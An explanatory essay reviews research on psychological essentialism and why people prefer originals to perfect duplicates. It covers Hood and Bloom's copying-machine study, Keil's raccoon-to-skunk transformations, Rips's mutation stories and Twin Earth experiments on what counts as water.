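# Psychological essentialism and the preference for originals over perfect duplicates

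## What does it mean to prefer an original to a perfect duplicate?

The preference for originals is the tendency to value a particular object, artwork, animal or person above an exact copy of it. For example, a four-year-old may have slept with the same blanket since infancy. If a machine made a copy that matched it thread for thread, including its stains and smell, she couldn't tell the two apart by inspecting them. But if she could take only one home, she might still insist on the old one. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) offered young children a similar choice, using a pretend copying machine. The children were less likely to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object (a toy or blanket that a child loves intensely and usually sleeps with) than for a favourite toy.

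Adults make similar choices with more money at stake. Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, mention buyers who pay tens of millions of dollars for an original O'Keeffe when a perfect reproduction costs very little. They also describe a bag that Neil Armstrong's widow found in a closet after his death, a discoloured white one with a zip that would pass for rubbish if it had not been to the Moon.

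Much of the psychological research on choices between originals and duplicates draws on psychological essentialism, the idea that people believe things have hidden natures. This idea chiefly concerns how people think about categories, such as tigers or gold, and applying it to an individual object, such as one child's blanket, takes an extra step.

### Psychological essentialism and the essence placeholder

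Psychological essentialism is the intuitive belief that a thing has an underlying, unobservable nature that makes it what it is. In the review *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman writes that people believe categories such as "lion", "gold" or "girl" have a reality beyond surface appearances. Someone who thinks this way about wolves supposes that all wolves share some inner quality that gives them sharp teeth and makes them howl. On this view, a wolf cub that grows up among people will still turn into a wolf. Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (2001), in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts*, explain that the supposed essence both determines what belongs to the category and produces the features that people can see.

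Psychological essentialism is a claim about how people think, not about whether tigers or wolves really have essences. Gelman calls essentialism a cognitive bias. She holds that the belief is wrong even about biological species, whose members do not all share some identical inherent property.

People can believe that something has an essence without knowing what the essence is. Medin and Ortony (1989), in *Psychological essentialism*, introduced the term "essence placeholder" for this. A child may feel sure that boys and girls differ in some deep way but be unable to name the difference. Different beliefs can fill the placeholder for different things. For example, according to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, people often sort hammers and phones by purpose but may sort gold or coal by material.

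*Psychological essentialism in children* (Gelman, 2004) distinguishes several senses of "essence". A sortal essence is a defining characteristic, as being the mother of someone's parent defines a grandmother. A causal essence produces and maintains the typical features of a kind. Tiger DNA might be the causal essence of tigers, but being striped, ferocious and large could not be, since those are the features to be explained. People may have a specific essence in mind, such as H2O for water, or only a placeholder, meaning they assume an essence exists without knowing what it is. The psychological research concerns causal essences that people represent as placeholders.

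The evidence for psychological essentialism is indirect because experimenters can't ask a four-year-old to point to an unknown essence. Gelman compares the search to detecting planets that astronomers can't see but can infer from their pull on nearby stars. In transformation studies, for instance, researchers change an animal's appearance and ask participants what it is now. The thesis also has critics. According to *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, evidence that people's concepts are flexible is hard to reconcile with a belief in fixed essences.

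### The essence of a kind and the identity of an individual

Someone who believes in a tiger essence would presumably think that a machine's perfect copy of a tiger had it too. If they only wanted a tiger, they would have no reason to prefer either animal. Similarly, a belief about what makes something a blanket cannot explain why the child wants one blanket and refuses the other, because both are blankets. She cares about what makes this individual blanket the one she has always had.

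Gelman and Echelbarger treat the essentialism of categories and people's attention to an object's history as "related but distinct". They take an essence to be inborn and shared by every member of a natural category, whereas a history is acquired by an individual. Artifacts have histories too, but in their view people do not essentialize artifact categories such as cups and tables. Essences and histories are similar in that both can be invisible, people think of both as lasting, and people sometimes believe that both have causal power, as when believers expect a sacred object to heal. In *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman similarly distinguishes her subject from the essentialism of personal identity, which includes the belief that each person has a "true self".

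Gelman has not always drawn the boundary of psychological essentialism in the same place. Her 2004 review opens with an art collector who pays more for an original than for an exact copy, and offers essentialism as a framework for understanding the collector. In *Artifacts and Essentialism* (2013), she argued for extending essentialism to individual artifacts, with an object's history as the non-obvious feature, while granting "significant differences" from the essentialism of natural kinds. Whether or not both are called essentialism, an experiment in which children deny that a raccoon can become a skunk is evidence about kinds, and does not show whether the same children would mind having a teddy bear replaced with a copy.

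### Same thing, or exactly alike

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "the same": numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, and qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike. The child's blanket is numerically identical to the one she had as a baby, although it has faded and no longer looks the same. The machine's copy is qualitatively identical to her blanket but numerically distinct from it. The best-known hard case for numerical identity is the ship of Theseus, which *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* recounts. Caretakers replace every part of an old ship over the years, and it is unclear whether the ship still exists at the end.

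Preschool children already distinguish an individual object from its duplicate. In an experiment that Gelman and Echelbarger describe, four- and five-year-olds saw two identical Winnie-the-Pooh dolls. One doll was in the room while the child drew a picture, and an experimenter brought in the other afterwards. When asked whether the second doll knew what the picture showed, the children said no. They kept track of which doll had been in the room, even though both had the same name and looked the same.

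An intrinsic property, such as mass, shape or chemical composition, belongs to a thing considered by itself. A historical property, such as having gone to the Moon, depends on what happened to the thing. Relational properties, such as belonging to somebody, often depend on history too. Gelman and Echelbarger quote the philosopher Frank Snare's observation that "a stolen apple doesn't look any different from any other".

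Here, a "perfect duplicate" means a second object with the same intrinsic physical properties as the original but a different history. An object's history often leaves intrinsic marks. When people see a dented can, they infer at once that somebody dropped it. A perfect duplicate of the can would have the same dent even though it had never fallen.

### The logic of the duplicate test

A perfect duplicate has the same intrinsic physical properties as the original, so a person who values things only for those properties would value the two equally. Someone who knows that the two match and still values the original more must be responding to something other than those properties. That leaves the object's history, its relation to some person, or a hidden property that the valuer believes it has.

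An everyday comparison doesn't support this inference. A scuffed toy and its new replacement differ in texture and smell, and a child might simply like the old texture. A perfect duplicate rules out that explanation but doesn't show which of the remaining sources is behind the preference. A single fact may also belong to more than one source. For example, the fact that a grandmother knitted a sweater is part of the sweater's history and also connects it to her grandchild.

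The set-up makes the original and the duplicate identical only in their physical properties, so a person can still believe that the original has a hidden property the duplicate lacks. For example, someone can accept that two sweaters match atom for atom and still feel that one of them holds some trace of its former owner. Another person may think that the original sweater contains nothing the copy lacks, but want it because of whose it was. Both will choose the original, so the choice alone does not show which reason a person has.

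A case from Tibet shows how easily the two readings can be confused. Officials searching for the fourteenth Dalai Lama showed a small boy a set of objects, some of which had belonged to the thirteenth, and he picked out the authentic ones without hesitation. Paul Bloom and Susan Gelman took the procedure as cross-cultural evidence of essentialism because, they reasoned, the officials must have thought the objects had acquired an invisible essence that only the right boy could discern. In *On essentialism*, a blog post about this argument, a sceptic wonders whether the officials believed the objects had any hidden essence. The story as told is also consistent with their believing only that the boy and the previous Dalai Lama were the same person, who would naturally know his own things.

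The argument also depends on the child knowing that the copy is exact. If she doubts this, she may prefer the original for its intrinsic properties, and her choice is then no evidence that she cares about its history. The copy also has a history. It has just come out of an astonishing machine, which may make it the more exciting object, so a child who picks it could be responding to where it came from.

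### Candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons for valuing an original more, and each of them predicts something different.

One explanation is contagion, the belief or feeling that physical contact passes some quality of a person into an object. Adults recoil from things that Hitler touched. The supposed quality can be moral. Gelman and Echelbarger report a study in which children aged five to seven said they would become meaner if they received a mean child's heart. If contagion explains the value of an original, then the amount of contact should matter, and contact with a hated person should lower the value while contact with an admired person raises it.

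A second possible reason to prefer an original is the maker's achievement. Painting an original is much harder than reproducing it. If this explanation is right, an object's value should depend on how it was made, regardless of whether anyone famous handled it later. Gelman and Echelbarger describe an experiment by Marsh and colleagues in which children who had built a toy preferred it to an identical toy they had not built. Children who had only interacted with a toy, or drawn a picture of it, showed no such preference. This is good evidence that making an object adds something beyond familiarity, but it doesn't show whether people value achievement in general, since the children were judging their own work.

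If an object's value comes from a personal relationship, a blanket should matter to its owner but not to a stranger. That relationship can be very recent. Experimenters have shown children sets of three identical objects, told them "this is yours" of one, and then scrambled the objects' positions. According to Gelman and Echelbarger, children of two, three and four liked their own object best. Any study in which people choose between their own original and somebody else's copy therefore has to account for the effect of ownership alone. Gelman points out that a child may also love an attachment object, such as a blanket, for its colour or texture, or because it was a birthday present and reminds the child of the day. An exact copy would have the same colour and texture and should bring back the memory about as well, so these reasons do less to explain why a child would refuse the copy.

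An economist might suggest that people prefer the original for its resale value. In that case, the preference should fade when the owner can never sell. Gelman and Echelbarger cite a survey by Frazier and colleagues in which college students in the United States and England priced objects such as the very first lightbulb or a chunk of the Berlin Wall above ordinary counterparts. The students also said they had a stronger wish to own and touch the authentic objects. Resale value could explain the wish to own them, but the wish to touch them is harder to explain that way. However, the ordinary counterparts were not duplicates. The first lightbulb was compared with an ordinary household one, which presumably looks quite different. Resale value also can't fully explain the preference, because it doesn't explain why other buyers would pay more for the original.

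The remaining possibility is that people doubt that the copy is perfect. A parenting website quoted by Gelman and Echelbarger advises parents to buy an identical spare of a beloved toy and swap the two regularly, because otherwise they "won't smell or feel the same". Children who have been given such spares have good reason to distrust a stranger's promise of an exact match, and so do adults who have bought replicas. If this doubt explains the preference for originals, the preference should shrink as people become convinced that the copy is exact.

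More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the mix probably varies by object. A four-year-old's blanket has little resale value, so price is unlikely to explain the child's attachment to it. Most people who find Armstrong's bag exciting never met him, so a personal connection can't explain their excitement. With an O'Keeffe, the identity of the maker, the market value and the fact that a famous person touched it could all matter. A result about one of these objects is therefore weak evidence about the others.

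### What people prefer, why, and whether they should

Researchers can observe what people prefer by recording which object a child takes home or what a bidder pays. To learn why, they have to vary one possible explanation while holding the others constant. Whether people should prefer originals is a philosophical question. A complete psychological account would not answer it, though it would change what there is to argue about.

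Two people might each refuse to swap an old sweater for a perfect copy. One believes that the wool holds something of its former owner. If it doesn't, her preference may rest on a false belief. The other wants the sweater his grandmother knitted, and she did knit this one. He has made no factual mistake, so a critic would have to argue that who knitted it is not worth caring about.

*Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* reports the philosopher Gregory Currie's view that an original painting and a copy differ in an aesthetically relevant way only if there is a perceptible difference between them. Currie's claim concerns aesthetic value and sets forgery and deception aside, so a person could accept it and still want the original for some other reason. In *Looking Beyond the Obvious*, Gelman considers the usefulness of attending to an object's history, which can help people keep track of contamination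 and discover causal patterns but may also feed superstition. The habit's overall usefulness does not settle whether the child with the blanket or the collector with the O'Keeffe is making a mistake.

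## Does hidden nature or appearance decide what something is?

A thing's appearance usually matches its hidden nature. An animal that looks like a raccoon has a raccoon's insides and had raccoon parents. To find out which one people use to decide what something is, psychologists invent cases in which appearance and hidden nature conflict. The cases involve kinds, such as raccoons and water, for which the theory of psychological essentialism should work best.

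### Raccoons that look like skunks

Frank Keil described the best-known transformation studies in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). In one story, surgeons alter a raccoon until it looks like a skunk. The child sees pictures of the animal before and after the operation, and an interviewer asks what it is now. Keil also told stories about artifacts, such as a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder. He scored each answer 1 if the child thought the thing had become the new kind, 2 if the child couldn't decide, and 3 if the child thought it was still the old kind.

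Scores for living things rose steeply with age. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated Keil's averages from his graphs. Kindergartners (average age five years and eight months) scored about 1.75, second graders (seven and a half) scored 2.5, and fourth graders (nearly ten) scored 2.8. For artifacts, the same groups scored 1.4, 1.2 and 1.3. If older children had become reluctant to say that anything changes its identity, their scores for artifacts such as coffeepots would have risen too, so the change with age was specific to natural things.

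Even the younger children did not judge by looks alone. In an easier version of the task, the animal only wore a costume, and three-year-olds understood that it was still the same kind of animal, though two-year-olds did not. Gelman reports that children of four or five deny that a cactus can become a porcupine. They find it harder to judge when surgery makes one animal look like another.

However, Keil's interviewers challenged simple answers and often told a child what parents the altered animal had and what babies it would have. This can make a child think harder, but it can also suggest that her first answer was wrong. Asplin ran a version with a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know the hypotheses, testing fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults. For familiar animals and plants, the seven-year-olds' first answers averaged 1.0, the ten-year-olds' 1.35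 and the adults' 1.6, while answers about artifacts averaged about 1.0 in every age group. She replicated Keil's pattern, but her participants scored lower, with adults scoring about the same as his kindergartners.

Her participants gave the animal's old nature more weight when the interviewer asked what kind of babies it would have. The averages rose to 1.48, 1.73 and 2.27. Eight of the 45 participants consistently said that the animal had become the new kind but would still have babies of the old kind. They apparently believed that something of the raccoon had survived the operation, but that it did not determine what the animal was.

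The reasons people gave also changed with age. Seven-year-olds mostly pointed to visible features, such as stripes. Asplin classed only one of their 210 reasons as biological, compared with 46 of the adults' 220. Biological reasons included remarks that the outside had changed but the inside had not. For artifacts, older participants talked more about what the thing was for.

### Insides, upbringing and seeds

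Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, suspected that younger children know more than Keil's task showed, because the child has to choose between two animals while looking at a picture that favours one of them. Keil also never changed an animal's insides while leaving its outside alone. In a simpler task, Gelman and Wellman showed 17 four-year-olds and 14 five-year-olds a picture of, for instance, a dog, and asked them to imagine taking out the blood and bones so that only the outside was left. They then asked whether it was still a dog and whether it could still bark and eat dog food. They asked the same questions about taking off the fur, and about the dog standing up, to check whether children thought that any change at all would alter what the dog was.

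Removing the insides mattered most. Across seven items of this sort, children said that the thing had lost its identity 72 per cent of the time when its insides were gone, 35 per cent when its outside was gone and 12 per cent when it had only moved. The corresponding figures for saying that it could no longer do what it usually did were 92, 29 and 15 per cent. But children said only 17 per cent of the time that emptying a container, such as a jar or a refrigerator, changed what it was, so they weren't just following a rule that insides always count.

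The comparison between insides and outsides isn't quite even, because removing a dog's blood and bones takes away most of its body, while removing its fur takes away only a thin layer. Gelman and Wellman made the outside layer thin on purpose, since removing more might have taken away something essential. The seven items also included a car without its motor and a book without its pages. Preschoolers evidently know that a thing's insides can matter more than its surface, but they apply this to machines as readily as to animals, and they could know it without believing in essences.

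Their experiments on upbringing test that belief more directly, because an essence need not be a removable part. Twenty-five children, aged between four and five and a half, heard about a calf named Edith who went to live with pigs soon after birth. The pigs looked after her, and she never saw another cow. The picture of the newborn did not show her tail. The experimenter asked whether the grown-up Edith would have a straight tail or a curly one, and whether she would say "moo" or "oink". Over five such animals, children predicted the physical features of the birth species 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and predicted its behaviour even more often.

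The experimenter had called Edith a cow, so the children may simply have reported what they associate with cows. Gelman and Wellman checked this by asking twelve other children what the baby animals were like already. These children credited the newborns with the adult behaviours 87 per cent of the time. The answers about mooing are therefore weak evidence that children believe in hidden potential, since they may have thought that Edith could already moo. However, the children credited the newborns with the adult physical features only 40 per cent of the time. The rise from 40 to 67 per cent suggests that children expected new features to appear, even in an animal raised only among pigs.

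A further experiment avoided category names. The experimenter showed 25 children a seed "that came from an apple", for example, and said that someone had planted it in a flowerpot among flowers. Children close to five went by the seed's origin on 6 of 7 items. The twelve children nearer four averaged 4.2, about what guessing would produce, because seven of them went by origin on nearly every item while the other five nearly always went by the surroundings. Gelman and Wellman think that these five may not yet have known what a seed is, and a child who thinks seeds are plant food has no reason to expect an apple tree.

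### What changes with age and place

Much of the change between four and ten seems to come from learning facts about particular things. Even three-year-olds partly understand that insides and outsides can differ. In another of Gelman and Wellman's tasks, children saw a pig, a piggy bank and a cow, and had to say which two looked alike and which two had the same kind of insides. Three-year-olds answered about 7 of 12 such questions correctly, and four-year-olds nearly 9. At four, children expect a calf to grow into a cow, and by five most expect a seed to grow into its own kind of plant. Between seven and ten, they come to deny that surgery can turn a raccoon into a skunk.

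The tasks also differ in whether the experimenter identifies the animal. The experimenter told children that Edith was a cow, but in the raccoon story they had to decide for themselves what the animal was. According to Gelman, young children reason well about a hidden nature once a trusted adult has told them what something is, but they tend to rely on shape and other visible cues when they have to classify it themselves. The parts of essentialism also don't all develop together. For example, first graders who learn that a trait is inborn do not conclude that it cannot change.

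Children's essentialism also varies with where they grow up, though less for animals than for groups of people. Gelman reports that studies consistently find essentialism about animal kinds across the world. She also cites a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues compared children aged three to six in China and the United States. With age, American children increasingly judged features to be inborn, stable and inflexible, while Chinese children increasingly judged the members of a category to be alike. Both judgments are part of essentialism, so a researcher who measured only one might conclude that essentialism was increasing in only one of the countries. Children also differ in what they think carries the essence. Waxman and colleagues found that children from the Menominee, a Native American people, were more likely than children in three non-Native communities to say that blood carries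 it.

Beliefs about groups of people vary more. Vezo children in Madagascar tended to treat the difference between Vezo and Karany as inborn, although adults defined the groups by occupation and religion. The same children mostly did not treat the difference between Vezo and a neighbouring group, the Masikoro, as inborn. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (Noyes and Keil, 2020), 240 American children aged four to nine learned about an invented social group through general statements about its members. Four- and five-year-olds attributed the members' shared properties to upbringing. Older children attributed biological properties to an essence and cultural ones to upbringing. A child can therefore believe that a category is real and informative without attributing this to anything inside its members.

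### Rips's mutants and a retest

Lance Rips tested adults with stories about creatures that change form, published in *Similarity, typicality, and categorization* (1989). In the mutation story, a bird-like creature encounters toxic waste and comes to look and act like an insect. It later mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like young. In the maturation story, bird-like young called sorps naturally grow into insect-like adults called doons, and the offspring of two doons are sorps. Readers rated whether the mutated creature, or the young sorp, was more typical of a bird or an insect, and whether it was more likely to be a bird or an insect.

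The two ratings differed. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, estimated Rips's averages from his graphs and put them on a scale from 1 for the original category to 10 for the final one. The mutated creature scored 7.1 for typicality but 4.5 for likely category, so people thought it resembled an insect but was somewhat more likely to be a bird. The young sorp scored 3.2 for typicality and 5.8 for likely category, so people thought it resembled its original category but was slightly more likely to belong to the final one, as a tadpole looks like a fish but is a frog. Psychologists have often cited these results as evidence that people classify animals by essence.

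Hampton and colleagues noticed that the average category ratings, 4.5 and 5.8, were close to 5.5, the middle of the scale. An average near the middle can mean that everyone is unsure, that people are sure but evenly split, or that they are answering at random. To find out which, the researchers wrote 16 new stories and examined individual answers as well as averages. In one story, an animal looks and acts just like a hummingbird until toxic contamination makes it look and act just like a bee. Its young look and act like hummingbirds. In the maturation version, the same change results from natural development.

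Their first participants were 32 Princeton undergraduates, who rated typicality and likely category on scales from 1 to 10. After a mutation, typicality averaged 8.5 and category 4.8, much as Rips had found. However, the middling category score combined two groups' answers. Twenty students held that mutation left the animal's category unchanged, while the other twelve consistently said that the animal now belonged to the category it resembled. The twenty disagreed about maturation. Nine assigned both life stages to the original category, and only five gave Rips's predicted answer, that both belonged to the final one. Three thought that the category changed when an animal matured, and three followed no clear pattern.

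Hampton and colleagues then wondered whether asking both questions together had encouraged essentialist answers. Someone who rates both typicality and category for every creature may think the experimenter wants two different answers. In a second experiment, 48 new Princeton students each answered only one type of question. The gap between typicality and category disappeared, and only 8 of the 32 students who judged category showed any essentialist pattern in their answers.

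The third experiment was designed to elicit essentialist answers. Ninety-three undergraduates at the University of Georgia chose between the two categories before and after each change, so that they had to consider whether the animal had really changed kind. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The story given to 47 of them left out the offspring. The table shows how many people answered each way.

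| What people judged | People | Category followed appearance | Essentialist about mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality and category together | 32 | 12 (38%) | 20 (62%) |
| Category only | 32 | 19 (59%) | 8 (25%) |
| Category before and after, with offspring in the story | 46 | 37 (80%) | 6 (13%) |
| Category before and after, without offspring | 47 | 46 (98%) | 1 (2%) |

The direct question produced fewer essentialists, which surprised Hampton and colleagues. They had no firm explanation but noted that the students came from a different university and answered on a computer instead of on paper. Across all the conditions that mentioned the offspring, 7 of 110 people gave the full pattern that Rips had described. The last row of the table shows that without hummingbird chicks as a sign that something had stayed the same, almost nobody thought a creature had to remain what it was born as.

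### Causal homeostasis

These adults seem less essentialist than Keil's fourth graders, but they were given a different story. In Keil's story, surgery left the raccoon's insides unchanged, whereas in the adults' story, toxic contamination worked from the inside and changed how the animal behaved. Hampton and colleagues favour an account in which this difference matters.

On the causal homeostasis view, which follows the philosopher Richard Boyd and others, people think of a kind as a cluster of properties that cause and sustain one another. A camel's hump, for example, lets it go without water for long periods. When people decide whether an animal belongs to a kind, they give more weight to properties that cause other properties, and they ask how well its whole system of deep properties matches that of a typical member. The match can be partial, and it can change if the system changes.

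A strict essence, by contrast, is inherited and unchanging, and an animal either has it or doesn't. Appearance, behaviour and even internal processes are only evidence that the essence is present. The surgery story can't separate the two accounts, because a raccoon keeps both its essence and its inner workings after plastic surgery. The mutation story can separate them, because the chicks are evidence that whatever the animal inherited is intact. A strict essentialist should therefore still call it a hummingbird. Someone who reasons by causal homeostasis may conclude that an animal which now looks and behaves like a bee must have a bee's inner workings, and is therefore a bee.

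Students' written explanations give this account some support. One argued that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck, so a giraffe without one was now more likely to be a camel. Another thought that a creature was probably an octopus but was less confident because it had young like jellyfish. In the first experiment, ten of the twelve students who followed appearance mentioned something deeper at least once. In the third experiment, confidence fell from 4.4 to 4.0 after the change when the story included the offspring but did not fall when it left them out, so people were taking the offspring into account even when their answer went against that evidence.

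But the support is limited. In the second experiment, about half of the students who followed appearance wrote only about appearance and behaviour. Hampton and colleagues concede that the answers alone don't rule out the possibility that people were merely choosing the most useful name. If something looks and behaves just like a horse, "horse" is a useful name for it whatever its past. They doubt this explanation because they think people understand "Is it more likely to be a squirrel or a rabbit?" as a question about what the animal is.

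How much causal homeostasis differs from essentialism also depends on the version of essentialism. Gelman and Hirschfeld have suggested that people may think of an essence as something an animal can have to a greater or lesser degree, which is close to what Hampton and colleagues propose. The results from Hampton and colleagues are evidence mainly against an essence that is all-or-none and fixed at birth, and do not show that hidden structure is irrelevant. They describe an earlier study by Barton and Komatsu in which people judged that a horse with altered chromosomes was no longer a horse, even though it still looked like one.

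### Twin Earth

In the mutation stories, readers have to guess what has happened inside the animal, but a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam specifies the hidden difference. In 1975 he imagined Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but is a different compound from H2O. Philosophers have usually said that this liquid isn't water, and many took this to show that hidden structure alone decides what belongs to a natural kind.

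Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested whether other people agree. They recruited 600 participants online and kept the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a liquid, a metal or an animal on Twin Earth that had a different underlying nature from water, gold or tigers. Half read that it looked like the familiar thing, and half that it looked different too. They then chose one of three statements: that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that it was water in one sense but in another sense, thinking about what it really means to be water, was not truly water at all.

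When the appearance matched, the two-sense answer was the most popular for all three kinds, chosen by 68 per cent of those who read about gold, 54 per cent for water and 42 per cent for tigers. The philosophers' answer, that the thing was simply not a member, drew 26, 25 and 37 per cent. When the appearance differed too, between 69 and 81 per cent said it was simply not a member. The two-sense answer was less popular in this version, which suggests that people didn't choose it just because it is long and sounds thoughtful.

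A second group of 182 people rated the two halves of that statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the appearance matched, they averaged 4.73 for "there's a sense in which" the liquid is water and 4.39 for the claim that it is not truly water. Both averages are significantly above the midpoint of 4, though not by much. They could arise if some people accepted only the first statement and others accepted only the second. The forced choice is better evidence that the same person can accept both, because individuals endorsed both at once.

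Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria for membership in a natural kind, one based on superficial features and one on deeper causal properties. The Twin Earth liquid completely meets the first criterion for being water and completely fails the second. They compare the liquid to a person who paints for a living but cares only about money, whom people describe as an artist in one sense but not truly an artist in another. These cases differ from membership that comes in degrees, as with a stool with a very low back, which may be sort of a chair.

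The Twin Earth finding is hard to explain by causal homeostasis alone. A reader of the mutation story can infer bee-like workings from bee-like behaviour, but a reader of the Twin Earth story knows the chemistry is different. If she still says there is a sense in which the liquid is water, its familiar look, taste and use must affect her judgement directly, not just as evidence of its chemistry.

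### How context moves the balance

If people have two criteria for what something is, the situation may affect which one they use to answer yes or no. Tobia and colleagues tested this by asking 456 people to rate their agreement with a sentence such as "The liquid from Twin Earth is water" on a seven-point scale. In one version, a university science department had to provide students with water for a practical test. In another, a town had a rule against creating home pools of water without approval. A third gave no setting. People agreed least in the scientific version and most in the legal one, though the difference between the legal and neutral versions was not statistically significant. The setting accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

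Twin Earth is far from everyday life, so Tobia and colleagues also wrote a story about salmon that a laboratory has genetically modified to grow all year round. The fish look and taste like ordinary salmon. The story was given to 150 people online and to 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Both groups were more willing to call the fish salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about laboratory testing. The graduate students answered much like everyone else, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, readers were told in the story that the fish belonged to a different scientific category and that this made no difference for any other purpose, which gave them part of the distinction they drew.

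Occupation and education also seem to shift the balance. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* reports that chemical composition counted for more in Italian chemists' judgments of what is water than in laypeople's, though even for the chemists H2O was only part of the concept. Barbara Malt had found in 1994 that the amount of H2O people believe a liquid contains does not settle whether they call it water. They estimated tea at 91 per cent H2O and salt water at 83 per cent, yet considered only the salt water a kind of water. One reply is that tea is water and merely has a more useful name.

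The same paper describes research by Machery and colleagues in ten countries that used a Twin Earth liquid and a story about lemons that come to resemble oranges after an explosion. Indonesian and Indian participants were more likely than Americans to give the essentialist answer about the lemons, but less likely to give it about the liquid. More educated people gave more essentialist answers, especially about the liquid. Ranking countries as more or less essentialist would therefore be misleading, since the order depends on the example. The effect of education also suggests that some of what looks like a natural belief in hidden essences comes from chemistry lessons.

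Whether people call something "water" or "salmon" thus depends partly on its hidden structure, and how much it does varies with the occasion and the speaker. A perfect duplicate would meet both criteria, hidden structure and appearance, as well as the original does. Its origin would differ, but origin alone had little effect on how people classified kinds. When Hampton and colleagues left out the offspring, every student still knew how the animal had begun life, and 46 of 47 classified it by what it had become. Someone who turns down an exact copy of an old blanket gives origin much more weight than those students did.

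## Do young children want their own toy back rather than a copy?

Most young children who sleep with a particular blanket or soft toy want that one back rather than an exact copy. The main evidence is the copying-machine experiment in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, by Bruce Hood of the University of Bristol and Paul Bloom of Yale University.

### The copying machine

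Hood and Bloom's machine was a conjuror's cabinet made of two boxes. Thomas (2018), in *Does childhood toys carry the same value?*, describes how they demonstrated it to children aged three to six. An experimenter put a green block in one box, shut both boxes and turned some knobs. The first box buzzed, and a few moments later so did the second. When the doors opened, each box held a green block, because the experimenters had secretly added a matching one.

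Parents had brought each child's attachment object to the laboratory or, if the child had none, a toy or doll that the child liked. An attachment object had to be something the child regularly slept with and had owned for at least a third of their life. The experimenter asked whether the machine could copy the object, and then whether the child wanted the old one or the new one back. The machine never produced a second toy, and every child got their own object back whatever they answered. The experimenters revealed the trick at the end.

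All the children who had brought an ordinary toy let the experimenter copy it, and almost two-thirds of them chose the supposed copy. Of the 22 children with an attachment object, four refused to have it copied. Thirteen of the other 18 wanted the original back, and five took the copy.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about how many children refused. Allan (2017), in *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment*, gives the same figures as Thomas. But the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* puts the refusals at a quarter, and Gelman and Echelbarger write that most of the attached children would not let the experimenter put the object in the machine. Four refusals out of 22 is 18 per cent. The difference matters because a refusal is harder to interpret than a choice. A child who won't put her blanket in a strange machine may just be afraid that it will damage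 the blanket.

Without the refusals, the result is modest. If all 18 children had chosen at random between the two toys, 13 or more would have picked the original about one time in twenty. However, 50% is probably too high a baseline, since children with ordinary toys leaned towards the copy, which Gelman and Echelbarger attribute to its novelty and "wow" factor. The attached children were also offered a novel copy, but most of them chose the original.

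A more serious limit is that Hood and Bloom compared children who had an attachment object with children who didn't. The first group may have differed in other ways, for example by being warier of unfamiliar machines. A stronger design would have each attached child also bring an ordinary toy. If the same child gave up the toy but kept her attachment object, her temperament couldn't explain the difference. The result may also apply only in some parts of the world, because attachment objects are common mainly in Western countries, where young children often sleep apart from their parents.

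### The Queen's goblet

In their second study, Hood and Bloom used objects that meant nothing personal to the children. They showed six-year-olds a metal goblet and said it was special, either because it was made of silver or because it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The machine then appeared to copy it. According to the University of Bristol, the children thought the copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but the Queen's goblet was worth more than any copy.

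The silver goblet is a good control because a machine that reproduces an object's material also reproduces what makes silver valuable, but it can't make the Queen have owned the copy. If the children had thought that copies were always inferior, or that the machine did a poor job, they should have valued the silver copy less too. They seem to have understood that a copy could be special for being silver but not for having belonged to the Queen.

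But the children were estimating what a goblet was worth, and their estimates may reflect what they thought adults would pay for it. They might not have cared which one they took home. Hood and Bloom write only that children "often" valued the Queen's possession more, so the preference was not universal. The children were also six or seven, older than many of those in the first study, so the result with the silver goblet doesn't show that a three-year-old would have trusted the machine.

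A later study, which Gelman and Echelbarger describe, covered a wider range of ages and objects. Children aged four to twelve said how much people would pay for objects such as a flag pin belonging to President Obama and a similar one belonging to the experimenter's father. The average was $62,657 for Obama's pin and $98 for the father's. By the age of five, children consistently gave higher prices to celebrities' possessions, though a few enormous guesses could have inflated the averages. Unlike adults, children did not give higher prices to original creations, such as the very first teddy bear. They therefore seem to value a famous owner at an earlier age than a historic origin.

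### An old toy or a new one

Gelman and Davidson (2016), in *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, offered real replacements instead of using the machine. They asked 36 three-year-olds to choose between an old, visibly used toy and a new, more attractive one of the same type, such as an old blanket and a brand-new one. In some pairs the old toy was the child's own, and in others the child had never seen either toy. The children preferred the old toy only when it was theirs, so they did not have a general taste for worn things.

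Psychologists have since taken Hood and Bloom's study to show that children place special value on attachment objects and stuffed animals, but not on everything they own. This fits the behaviour of the other children in the study, who readily exchanged an ordinary favourite toy for its supposed copy.

The new toys in Gelman and Davidson's experiment were not perfect duplicates, however. The experiment shows that three-year-olds will turn down a better-looking toy to keep their own, but it doesn't show whether they would still do so if the new toy smelled and felt the same.

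The children also chose on behalf of the researcher. Gelman and Echelbarger explain that the children thought an adult with no connection to the old toy would prefer the newer one. A three-year-old apparently understands that her blanket is special to her but not to everyone. The Queen's goblet is different, because even people who never met the Queen are supposed to see its extra value.

### What belongs in a museum

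Asking people what belongs in a museum is one way to measure this public kind of value. Frazier and Gelman (2009), in *Developmental Changes in Judgments of Authentic Objects*, showed pairs of photographs to 112 children, from preschool to fourth grade, and 119 college students. Each pair contained an authentic object and an inauthentic one. The participants said which of the two belonged in a museum and which they would want to have.

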